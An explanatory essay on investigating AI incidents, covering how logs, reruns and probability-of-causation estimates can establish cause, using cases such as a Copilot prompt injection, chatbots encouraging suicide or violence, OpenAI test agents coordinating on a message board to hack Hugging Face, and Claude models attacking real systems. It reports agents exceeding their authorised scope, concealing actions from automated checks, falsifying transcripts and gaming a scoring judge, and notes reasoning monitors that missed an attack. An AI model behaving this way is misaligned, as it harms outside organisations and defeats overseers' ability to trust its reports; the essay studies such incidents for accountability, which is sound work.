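The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Microsoft needed to repair the scaffolding if the filter never ran, or improve the filter if it ran and missed the instructions. In the second case, an attacker might still get past the current filter by wording the email differently. Ezell and colleagues therefore also want the change logs for the patch, to see which problem Microsoft fixed.

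The filter's log is better evidence than the model's chain of thought because it directly records what the filter did. A chain of thought can misstate the model's reasons, and training can make it even less reliable. Ezell and colleagues cite OpenAI research which found that penalising models for writing about cheating can lead them to hide it.

An investigator can check the reasoning text by giving the same email to the same version of Copilot, with an added label saying that the text came from an outside sender. If the leak stopped, Copilot had probably treated the instructions as if they came from its user. That explanation would be less likely if the leak continued.

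### Rerunning an incident

An experiment like this reconstructs an incident, which requires more than a transcript. The investigator needs the exact versions of the model and scaffolding. They need the settings, including the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, and the random seed, a number that fixes those choices. They also need everything the model received, including the system prompt, any saved memories about the user, and any web pages or files it read.

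When the system is an agent, investigators also need a record of the state of its tools. Ezell and colleagues mention a 2024 incident in which the AI researcher Buck Shlegeris asked an agent to connect to another computer on his network, then forgot about it. The agent made changes that left that computer unusable. An investigator who reran the agent on a computer with different software installed might find that the same commands do no damage. To reproduce the failure, they would need a copy of the original computer as it was before the agent connected.

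Reproducing the conversation can be difficult even with the developer's help. The developer must have kept the old version in working order. Small differences in how a large service schedules its calculations can also change a reply when the seed is the same, so the investigator should still run the conversation many times.

Reruns let the investigator use the formula for the probability of causation with far more confidence than a study of users would. Suppose the log shows that the safeguard was off on the night of the injury. The investigator reruns the man's last conversation 200 times without the safeguard and 200 times with it. The chatbot encourages self-harm in 30 of the runs without it and in 3 of the runs with it. The risk ratio is 30/3, or 10, so the probability that the missing safeguard caused a given harmful reply is

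1 − 1/10 = 0.9

or 90%. Both of the formula's assumptions are reasonable here, because the investigator decides which runs have the safeguard, and switching a safeguard off is unlikely to prevent harmful replies. The 90% is for the reply, though, and not for the injury.

Reconstruction may also require grey-box or white-box access, for instance to find out which features of the conversation the model was responding to. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers prepare for serious incidents by arranging on-site access or special interfaces for investigators.

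### Chat logs donated by harmed users

Researchers can sometimes get logs without a developer's help, because users can donate their own. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026), a Stanford-led study, analysed logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, or whose families reported it. The researchers recruited participants through a survey and the Human Line Project, a support organisation. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations.

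The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be sentient. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored every message from 0 to 10 on each code, with the three preceding messages as context. On 560 examples that the researchers also coded, its decisions matched the human majority 78% of the time, though agreement varied a lot between codes.

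Chatbots flattered or affirmed the user in more than 70% of their messages, and claimed or implied sentience in 21.2%. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs. Two researchers checked every message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages and 82 of 133 violent ones. The chatbots' responses to the confirmed messages were as follows:

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal messages | After violent messages |
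|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the harm or, for self-harm, suggested help | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

A chatbot could respond in more than one of these ways, so the columns don't add up to 100%. The paper reports that chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence in 33.3% of cases, but one passage gives 17%, which may be a mix-up with the rate at which they discouraged it. The percentages come from at most 19 people, some of whom may have sent many of the messages, so they are less precise than they look.

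The study shows that chatbots encouraged people who spoke of violence or suicide in real conversations, not just in tests designed by evaluators. In one log, a user who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend threatened to kill people there. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then take revenge. A log like this gives an investigator an exact starting point for a reconstruction.

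However, donated logs often lack the information needed to reconstruct what happened. The researchers couldn't identify the model that nine of the participants had used. The logs also don't always contain a user's whole history, and the researchers had no medical records to compare them with.

### Why these logs cannot measure risk

Moore and colleagues caution that their sample isn't representative and that their findings are correlations. All 19 participants used chatbots and reported harm, so the study has no comparison group. The researchers also left out logs that showed no signs of delusion, so we can't infer from the presence of delusions in all 19 how common they are among chatbot users.

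A comparison group would make the logs much more informative. Suppose researchers had full logs from 100 harmed users and from 100 similar users who came to no harm, and found that the chatbot had claimed to be sentient in 60 of the harmed users' logs and 30 of the others. The usual measure for such a study is the odds ratio:

(60/40) / (30/70) = 3.5

When a harm is rare, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio, so users whose chatbot claimed sentience would have about 3.5 times the risk of other users. If 60 of the unharmed users had received such claims, the harmed users' logs would be the same, but the ratio would be 1 and the claims would not be associated with harm.

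Even a ratio of 3.5 might be due to confounding, because people who are already losing touch with reality may be more likely to steer a chatbot towards talk of sentience. Moore and colleagues also found that conversations went on for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, and this finding has the same problem. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to express romantic interest.

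Chat logs can't show how chatbot users compare with non-users, because they contain no health data on people who don't use chatbots. But developers could supply logs from unharmed users to compare with those of harmed users. Moore and colleagues want developers to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers. A random sample of ordinary heavy users would be at least as valuable, because without it researchers can't tell whether the harmed users' conversations were unusual.

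### Who holds the logs after a death

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025. His parents found his conversations with ChatGPT and sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had coached him. OpenAI relied on the same conversations in its answer to the lawsuit that November, arguing that a full reading of the chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it.

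The full log is relevant to both claims, but neither claim settles causation. Earlier suicidal thoughts do not rule out the chatbot as a but-for cause, just as the injured man's depression does not. A hundred referrals to help might have made little difference if the chatbot was also assisting with a suicide plan. An investigator can check the log for such assistance, but still has to judge what Raine would have done if the chatbot had refused.

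The dispute in Soelberg's case is partly over who gets to see his conversations with the chatbot. The estate of his mother, Suzanne Adams, is suing OpenAI, and its complaint says the company declined to provide the full chat history, according to Fortune (2025). Dataconomy reports that the estate says OpenAI cited a separate confidentiality agreement. In one conversation the estate does have, the chatbot told Soelberg that a printer was probably tracking his movements, and that his mother either was knowingly protecting it or had been conditioned to keep it on. But the public chats contain no specific discussion of killing her or himself, according to Fox News' *Parents sue OpenAI, Sam Altman over teen's suicide*. The missing chats might contain such a discussion, or repeated advice to see a doctor, so they could help either side.

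The account was Soelberg's, and his estate is suing OpenAI separately in federal court. OpenAI asked the court to pause that case because it was too similar to the state one, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. He wrote that whether the chatbot's design caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused Soelberg's suicide, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The same log could support different answers to the two questions. For example, months of messages about a plotting mother might help explain the killing but explain much less of the suicide.

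No court has yet decided what caused any of these deaths. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI in early 2026, including those over the deaths of Raine and Adams, partly to handle the disputes over evidence that they shared. KQED reports that the families were still fighting their cases there in November.

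Courts have ordered OpenAI to hand over logs in other cases. In April 2026, a woman sued the company, saying her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. Within days, a California judge ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers the man's chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. A person harmed by someone else's use of a chatbot can therefore sometimes get that user's logs, even while the user is alive.

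Evaluators who aren't involved in a lawsuit can read the logs only if the court makes them public. In December 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep secret ChatGPT's conversations with the person who carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that February. Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, reports that she set their release for 8 December. Advice on tactics and on making weapons or explosives will stay sealed, along with some identifying details. These redactions are sensible, but they may hide the replies that matter most for assessing whether the chatbot helped with the attack.

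### Crash data from a Tesla

A car crash can leave evidence outside the manufacturer's control, as one did in *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025). In 2019, a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, while the driver was reaching for his phone. It hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

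The car had sent a package of data about the collision to Tesla's servers and then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs it couldn't find the data. A specialist working for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's Autopilot computer and showed that Tesla had received it. Tesla then found its copy, and denied hiding the data on purpose. At trial, the plaintiffs used the recovered data to argue that Autopilot had detected obstacles ahead but hadn't braked or warned the driver. Without the data, the jury would have had much less evidence about what the system had detected.

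In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million. Those percentages divide blame rather than causation, since the driver's inattention and the car's failure to brake could both be but-for causes of the crash.

In the Tesla case, the plaintiffs had a computer from which an expert could recover deleted files. A chatbot's user may have a transcript, but the filter results, version records and hidden reasoning text are on the company's servers. If the company deletes them or says it can't find them, the family has no other copy to examine.

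### Privacy and deleted logs

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, affairs and crimes, and about friends and relatives who never agreed to have their details stored. Keeping every conversation in case of an incident would create a record that hackers, police and employers might want. To address this risk, Ezell and colleagues propose that routine incident reports contain only redacted logs, and that developers keep fuller logs to share with investigators when a case requires it.

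A copyright case shows how courts may handle the privacy objection. News organisations suing OpenAI asked for 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI offered to hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' work, but in January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order to produce all 20 million, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had to remove identifying details first. National Law Review takes the ruling to mean that courts will expect companies to protect users by removing such details instead of withholding the logs.

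Removing names works well for a study of thousands of users, including the comparison group that Moore and colleagues lacked, but not for specific causation, because the investigator has to know which conversations were the injured person's. That person can usually consent, so the privacy objection is weakest where investigators most need an identifiable log. The objection is stronger when the user has died or is accused of doing harm.

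Deletion of logs is a harder problem. As of May 2025, Anthropic stored organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation, according to Ezell and colleagues. OpenAI also kept temporary chats and text generated through its developer interface for up to 30 days, according to Willison in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. Ordinary ChatGPT conversations stay in a user's account until the user deletes them, but the user can't see the system prompt or filter results there.

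If a developer had kept the injured man's logs for only 30 days, an investigator who arrived the morning after his injury would find records of only about one of the eight months. If the developer kept flagged conversations for longer, perhaps two years, it would still delete after 30 days any conversation in which the safeguard failed to detect his distress, and so lose the evidence of that failure.

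Ezell and colleagues propose storing complete logs for a default period, extending it when someone reports an incident, and keeping logs longer from the start where the risks are higher, such as when an agent can spend a user's money. This would help with the Shlegeris incident, where the damage was obvious at once. It would help less with a delusion that builds over months, unless the developer treats long, intense conversations as high-risk too.

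A court can also order a company to stop deleting logs. In May 2025, the judge handling evidence in the copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve logs that it would otherwise have erased, including temporary chats. VentureBeat reports that the order exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and customers with zero-retention agreements. Such an order can't recover logs that are already deleted, though a court may hold a deliberate deletion against the company.

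Under a zero-retention agreement, the developer stores no inputs or outputs unless the law requires it. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this, and Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible. They suggest that developers offer such agreements only to customers who meet strict conditions, which could at least reduce misuse. A customer that builds its own chatbot on the model can still store its users' messages and the replies. But if the developer hides the model's chain of thought, the customer can't store that, because it never receives it.

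## What investigators could establish about the agent intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's logs of the incident included the agents' raw reasoning and were far fuller than anything a chatbot user's family is likely to get. The agents also did the damage themselves, so nobody had to judge how a person would have reacted to a different reply. If logs alone can establish the cause of an AI incident, they should have done so here.

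OpenAI published a 37-page account on 26 August, and a 91-page report by outside investigators appeared the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They didn't see OpenAI's account before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

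According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal system. About 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack peaked on 11 July, and Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July.

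### Seven questions and the evidence for them

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

The investigators had a great deal of outside-the-box access to the incident, but not even black-box access to the main model involved. They couldn't query this unreleased research model, which was behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They also had no training records and couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, though they could ask for more data and several times got it.

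OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

| Agreed question | Main finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part, and what were they for? | A research model (about 95% of agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) | Transcripts, and OpenAI's word on what the research model was for |
| What instructions did the agents have? | To break into a program through one specified flaw | Transcripts |
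| What did they do, and in what order? | A timeline from the first messages to the end of the attack | Transcripts matched with messages |
| How did they reason? | Most wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked | Chain of thought |
| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Often from automated checks, rarely from people | Transcripts |
| Did they work together? | Yes, in projects involving hundreds of agents | Messages matched with transcripts |
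| Did the test itself contribute? | Yes, because many of its tasks were impossible | Transcripts, and the test designers' estimate |

The chain of thought was most useful for the fourth question. It suggests that the agents' main motive was to find out at Hugging Face how an automated judge worked. They expected the judge to read their transcripts and fail them if they hadn't used the specified flaw. Many were also looking for answers to the test, which someone who saw only the break-in might have assumed was the main motive. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, roughly 60 mainly wanted to learn about the judge and roughly 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' records.

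OpenAI's version of the test had no such judge. The agents' mistake may therefore have been a but-for cause of the attack. An investigator could test this by telling the agents how the scoring worked and running them again, but would need access to the model to do so.

The seventh question is easier to answer without the model. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents who looked for ways to cheat usually had one of these impossible tasks. Suppose that 35% of all the agents had an impossible task, but 80% of those on the message board did. An impossible task would then have made an agent

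(0.80 / 0.35) / (0.20 / 0.65) ≈ 7.4

times as likely to end up on the board. By the usual formula, the probability that the impossible task was what brought a given agent there would be 1 − 1/7.4, or about 86%. There would be little confounding if OpenAI assigned tasks without regard to how each agent would behave. The estimate is still rough, because agents drew one another in, and some with solvable tasks may have joined only because others were already there.

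### Questions outside the scope

The agreement excluded most questions about design causes, and those about how far the behaviour extended beyond this incident:

| Excluded question | What an investigator would need |
|---|---|
| Was this part of a wider pattern? | Transcripts from other tests and other months |
| Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances? | The model, to run under altered conditions |
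| How did the behaviour arise in training? | Training data and settings, and earlier versions of the model |
| Would the usual safeguards have stopped the attack? | The logged actions, to run through those safeguards |

The scope also left out the extent of the damage, OpenAI's own investigation, and its planned repairs.

An OpenAI researcher told the team that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why the agents took assignments from strangers on a message board. The investigators could not pursue this possible design cause. Access to the training records and an earlier version of the model would have let them find out what that training rewarded and check whether the earlier version also took such assignments.

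The intrusions also appeared to be part of a pattern. Several researchers said the models had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May. METR has recorded 44 cases in which leading developers' agents went against users' wishes, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But investigators can't calculate a rate from a list of incidents without also counting the runs in which nothing went wrong.

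Some readers thought OpenAI had kept too much out of scope. One commenter under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong criticized the company for setting very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", referring to the US board that investigates plane crashes, and suggested legislation if companies don't offer this voluntarily.

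Wijk and colleagues had partly addressed this in their report. They acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their answers to the seven questions, and note that OpenAI responded openly to their inquiries and shared more data when asked.

The commenter is right that the terms ruled out an answer about the design cause, but this doesn't make the other answers wrong. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, so METR and the commenter seem to agree on what a full investigation needs. They disagree more about whether to accept less in the meantime.

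### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. A sample chosen this way has the same weakness as the chat logs donated by harmed users. It is likely to leave out agents that could have joined the attack but didn't, so it can't show how often agents joined when they could.

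The investigators' transcripts also left out most of the attack. The investigators drew 100 messages at random from the message board, 15 of which concerned Hugging Face, and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found the agent behind only 3 of the 15. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found 6. It then repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of agent activity.

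For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. It chose them with a simple search for every ExploitGym run by either model that mentioned the message board during the incident. This selected agents by their exposure to the board rather than by what they did, so the investigators could now measure how many joined the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

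The team repeated its check with another 100 random messages. This time it traced 99 of them to an agent in its transcripts, and for 93 it found the exact action that posted the message. For most of the other six, that part of the transcript was missing. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it.

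With one miss in 100, the true share of missed messages could be as high as about 4.7%, so 95% is close to the lowest figure the sample supports. The method also can't detect an agent that never posted on this board. The agents had other ways to communicate, but the investigators think these carried only a small part of the traffic.

Even in the larger set, every agent had found the board, so the set can't show how much the board increased the chance of an attack, however convincing the messages look. A random sample of the tens of thousands of other agents would help. If no agent in that sample had tried to break into Hugging Face on its own, the board would look much more like a but-for cause.

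The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. Investigators need these times to establish cause, because a message can't have prompted something an agent did before reading it. The team estimated the missing times from moments when an agent had looked up the time, then tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of predictions were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The estimates are accurate enough to show that hundreds of agents joined after one of them announced a way in, but sometimes too imprecise to show which of two agents had an idea first.

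### When the logs are not independent

These findings depend on the logs being accurate. Agents had falsified parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, although every case the team found was a small and obvious test. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it, but they couldn't rule it out.

If agents might have altered the records, investigators need a second source that the agents can't write to, just as they need one when a company might fake its answers. For the Hugging Face attack, the victim's server records could be that source. Hugging Face reported cutting off access on 13 July, which matches the transcripts. Comparing messages with the transcripts of the agents that wrote them is a weaker check, because the agents might be able to change both.

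Developers could make this easier by copying each log entry, as the system writes it, to storage that agents can't reach. They could also give an outside body a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, which would no longer match the logs if anyone changed an entry. A fingerprint doesn't help if an entry was false from the start, so an investigator would still need to compare the entries with network traffic or the target's records.

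### AI agents as log readers

Many of the transcripts were millions of word fragments long. If the average was two million, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours per transcript and about 65 working years for all 1,300. The investigators had six days and gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI.

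The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as something harmless. The write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and a second analysis agent suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

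GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them about what was in the transcripts, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

This weakens some findings more than others. A person can confirm that agents recognised the attack as out of bounds by reading a few passages in which they wrote this, and the report quotes several. Counts, such as the number of agents with each motive, are less certain because the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully. Claims that something never happened are the weakest. A search for agents that considered warning a human returned ten cases, of which between three and six were real. A person can read the ten and discard the false ones, but can't find the cases the search missed. An early search for deception, for example, missed the falsified records altogether.

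Suppose a search catches 70% of real cases. If there were three cases and the misses were independent, it would miss all three less than 3% of the time. But if the model doing the search tends to classify one kind of deception as acceptable, it may do so every time, and a bigger search with the same model won't help. A different company's model might make different mistakes. The investigators could also have people label a random sample of passages and count how often the model's labels differ from theirs, as a study of donated chat logs did.

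### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. All three happened in tests built by a contractor, Irregular. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

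In August, while gathering transcripts for a planned METR investigation, Anthropic found a fourth case, a break-in from January. Its earlier review had missed the case because the AI agents choosing which transcripts to review had overlooked a group in which the model also had internet access. Preparing for the outside investigation therefore made the record more complete.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. One scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four again is reassuring, but a search that catches only half of such cases would still find all four one time in 16. Anthropic also tested a set of monitors that read a model's reasoning. They would have missed the most worrying incident because the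 model's reasoning led them to conclude that none of its targets were real.

Anthropic's staff had the models as well as the logs, so they could do what the investigators at OpenAI could not. They restarted the models partway through the first three incidents, sometimes after editing the evidence in front of them:

| Model | What the log shows | What the reruns added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation | Clearer hints that the internet was real made little difference. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
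| Internal research model | Broke into a company's systems, then stopped after concluding that they were real | In most reruns, it kept attacking |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, in four runs | It went ahead significantly less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack |

These reruns changed Anthropic's explanation. In July, it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, largely because the models wrote that they were in a simulation. It later said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue the task. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them individual results from the incident without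 the earlier context. Studies of the model's activations also gave weak evidence of this bias.

The second row of the table shows the risk of relying on a single log. In July, Anthropic had noted, with some caution, that its newest model was the one that stopped. The log was accurate, but the reruns suggest that the model stopped by luck.

### Model, test environment or contractor

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that because the same contractor built all the tests, the incidents are a problem in the test supply chain rather than four separate model failures. The open connection was a but-for cause. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated.

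But the connection wasn't sufficient. Anthropic thought that Claude could have reached the internet in all 141,006 of the runs it first reviewed, and only six of them led to a break-in, though in many runs the model may never have found the connection. The choice of model mattered too. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. If we take these rates at face value, and assume that a newer model would never do harm where Mythos 5 did not, the probability that a newer model would have avoided a given harmful action by Mythos 5 is

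1 − 30/80 ≈ 63%

Proper isolation would have prevented the real incident with a probability of nearly 100%. This figure and the 63% add up to more than 100%, which can happen when a harm has several but-for causes. The 63% is less certain than it looks because the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that they were in a simulation, which was true this time.

A separate case shows that Mythos 5 could cause harm without Irregular's mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs of a UK AI Security Institute test, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. This doesn't rule out the test environment as a contributing cause, since the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off.

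It is harder to divide responsibility between Anthropic and Irregular. Irregular chose the fictional company name that turned out to belong to a real one. The instructions from Anthropic didn't tell the models which systems they were allowed to attack, and Anthropic thinks clear limits would probably have kept them off the internet. Either company could have checked the connection or monitored the runs. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, but that is not a finding about cause. To learn how the misunderstanding arose, an investigator would need the contract, the configuration records and the messages between the two companies, none of which appear in a model's transcripts.

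Anthropic also searched its training process for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. The bias appeared in transcripts from training, but it didn't become more common as training went on, so the training tasks don't seem to have rewarded it directly. More training aimed at good behaviour reduced it. As with OpenAI's flattering update, a developer with every kind of access could narrow down the design cause but not identify it.

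Anthropic reached these conclusions itself. It has released the Mythos 5 transcript so others can check its analysis, and it signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) later announced wider, employee-like access for a METR team. Anthropic said in July, when it first described the planned review, that METR would also be able to run the models involved. This would let METR repeat the reruns that changed Anthropic's explanation.

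## Disputes over researchers' access to platform data

METR will have to rely on transcripts that Anthropic recorded and stored. Researchers who study social media have depended on company data for much longer, and several of their findings came into doubt because of what the company had done to the data or the platform. The best-documented case is a set of experiments that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran with outside academics during the 2020 US election.

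### Facebook with and without its algorithm

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one of these experiments, which tested what happens when people lose the algorithm that ranks their feed. The participants were 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part (Princeton SPIA, 2023). From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the rest kept the usual algorithm.

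People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content. On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content in the feed was 40.9% lower with the algorithm than without it. But removing the algorithm had no significant effect on how polarised people were after three months, and the paper concluded that algorithms may not be the root cause of growing polarisation.

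No outsider could have run this experiment alone. The browser-extension trial on X got round the company, but on a much smaller scale.

### Emergency changes during the study

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had changed Facebook's algorithm during the experiment. Around the election, the company made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Guess and colleagues didn't report these changes in their paper. Using a different dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% between election day, 3 November, and the following March.

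The groups were still randomly assigned and lived through the same election, so the difference between them was an effect of the feed. But for part of the study, the group that kept the algorithm had an emergency version of it, while readers wanted to know about the ordinary version. The phrase "without the chatbot" is similarly ambiguous about which version of the chatbot is meant.

We can roughly estimate how much this matters. If we set the untrustworthy share of the chronological feed at 100, the algorithm's share during the study was 59. The ordinary algorithm's share depends on how long the emergency changes were reducing it by 24%:

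| When the changes had their effect | Untrustworthy share with the ordinary algorithm | Gap between the ordinary algorithm and the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 59 | 41% |
| From 3 November, or 51 of the study's 91 days | 68 | 32% |
| Throughout the study | 78 | 22% |

On these figures, the ordinary algorithm would still have shown people less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed did, though the gap might have been only half as large. The gap would have disappeared only if changes that began on 3 November had reduced the share of untrustworthy content by about 73%.

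The estimate is rough because the two teams measured different things. Guess and colleagues counted posts from users with two or more reports against them, while Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news sites that a ratings organisation considers unreliable. The 24% figure also comes only from a before-and-after comparison. A surge of false stories about the election could have hidden part of the effect of the changes, and people may have read different news after the election for reasons unrelated to the algorithm.

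The result on polarisation is harder to adjust, because nobody knows how participants' attitudes would have responded to the ordinary algorithm. Even without the emergency changes, the experiment would only have tested taking the algorithm away from people who already had it, and the later study of X's feed found that switching an algorithm off doesn't reverse the effects of switching it on. So the experiment is fairly good evidence that three months without the algorithm did little to reduce polarisation among Americans during an election, but weak evidence that the algorithm hadn't helped to polarise them earlier.

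Meta replied that it had been open with the researchers at the time about what it was doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta and its academic partners also said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions. *Science*, which had published the study, printed the criticism with an editorial. Its editor, Holden Thorp, said no correction was warranted but that readers should know about the concerns. The paper had already warned that a different ranking system might give different results.

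These replies are compatible with the criticism. Even if Meta told its partners everything, a reader of the paper would not have learned that the algorithm had changed. Most of the 63 changes have no public record of their exact timing or effects, so outsiders can't work out the size of the problem.

The argument continued in late 2025. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, rejected a claim that academics in such projects had let industry partners control how they coded their variables. Their critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that findings based on a platform's own classifiers are hard for others to replicate. Even academics who have the final say over a definition may be unable to show outsiders how the company's software applied it.

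### Independence by permission

Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's official observer. He spent more than 500 hours in its meetings and interviewed 41 people on the two research teams. He concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy but was "independence by permission" and not a model for future work (interview in Hendrix, 2023, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*).

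The academics had better terms than most outside evaluators get. Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor findings, according to Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company. Guess called the project a successful way to produce credible evidence while protecting users' privacy.

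Wagner's doubts were about what the academics couldn't see. Because they weren't Meta employees, they had no access to raw data about individual users, but they could check the code and watch over a shared screen as Meta's researchers ran it. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One academic team asked for network data, which shows who is connected to whom, and believed Meta had refused. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data and that another team was doing so. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

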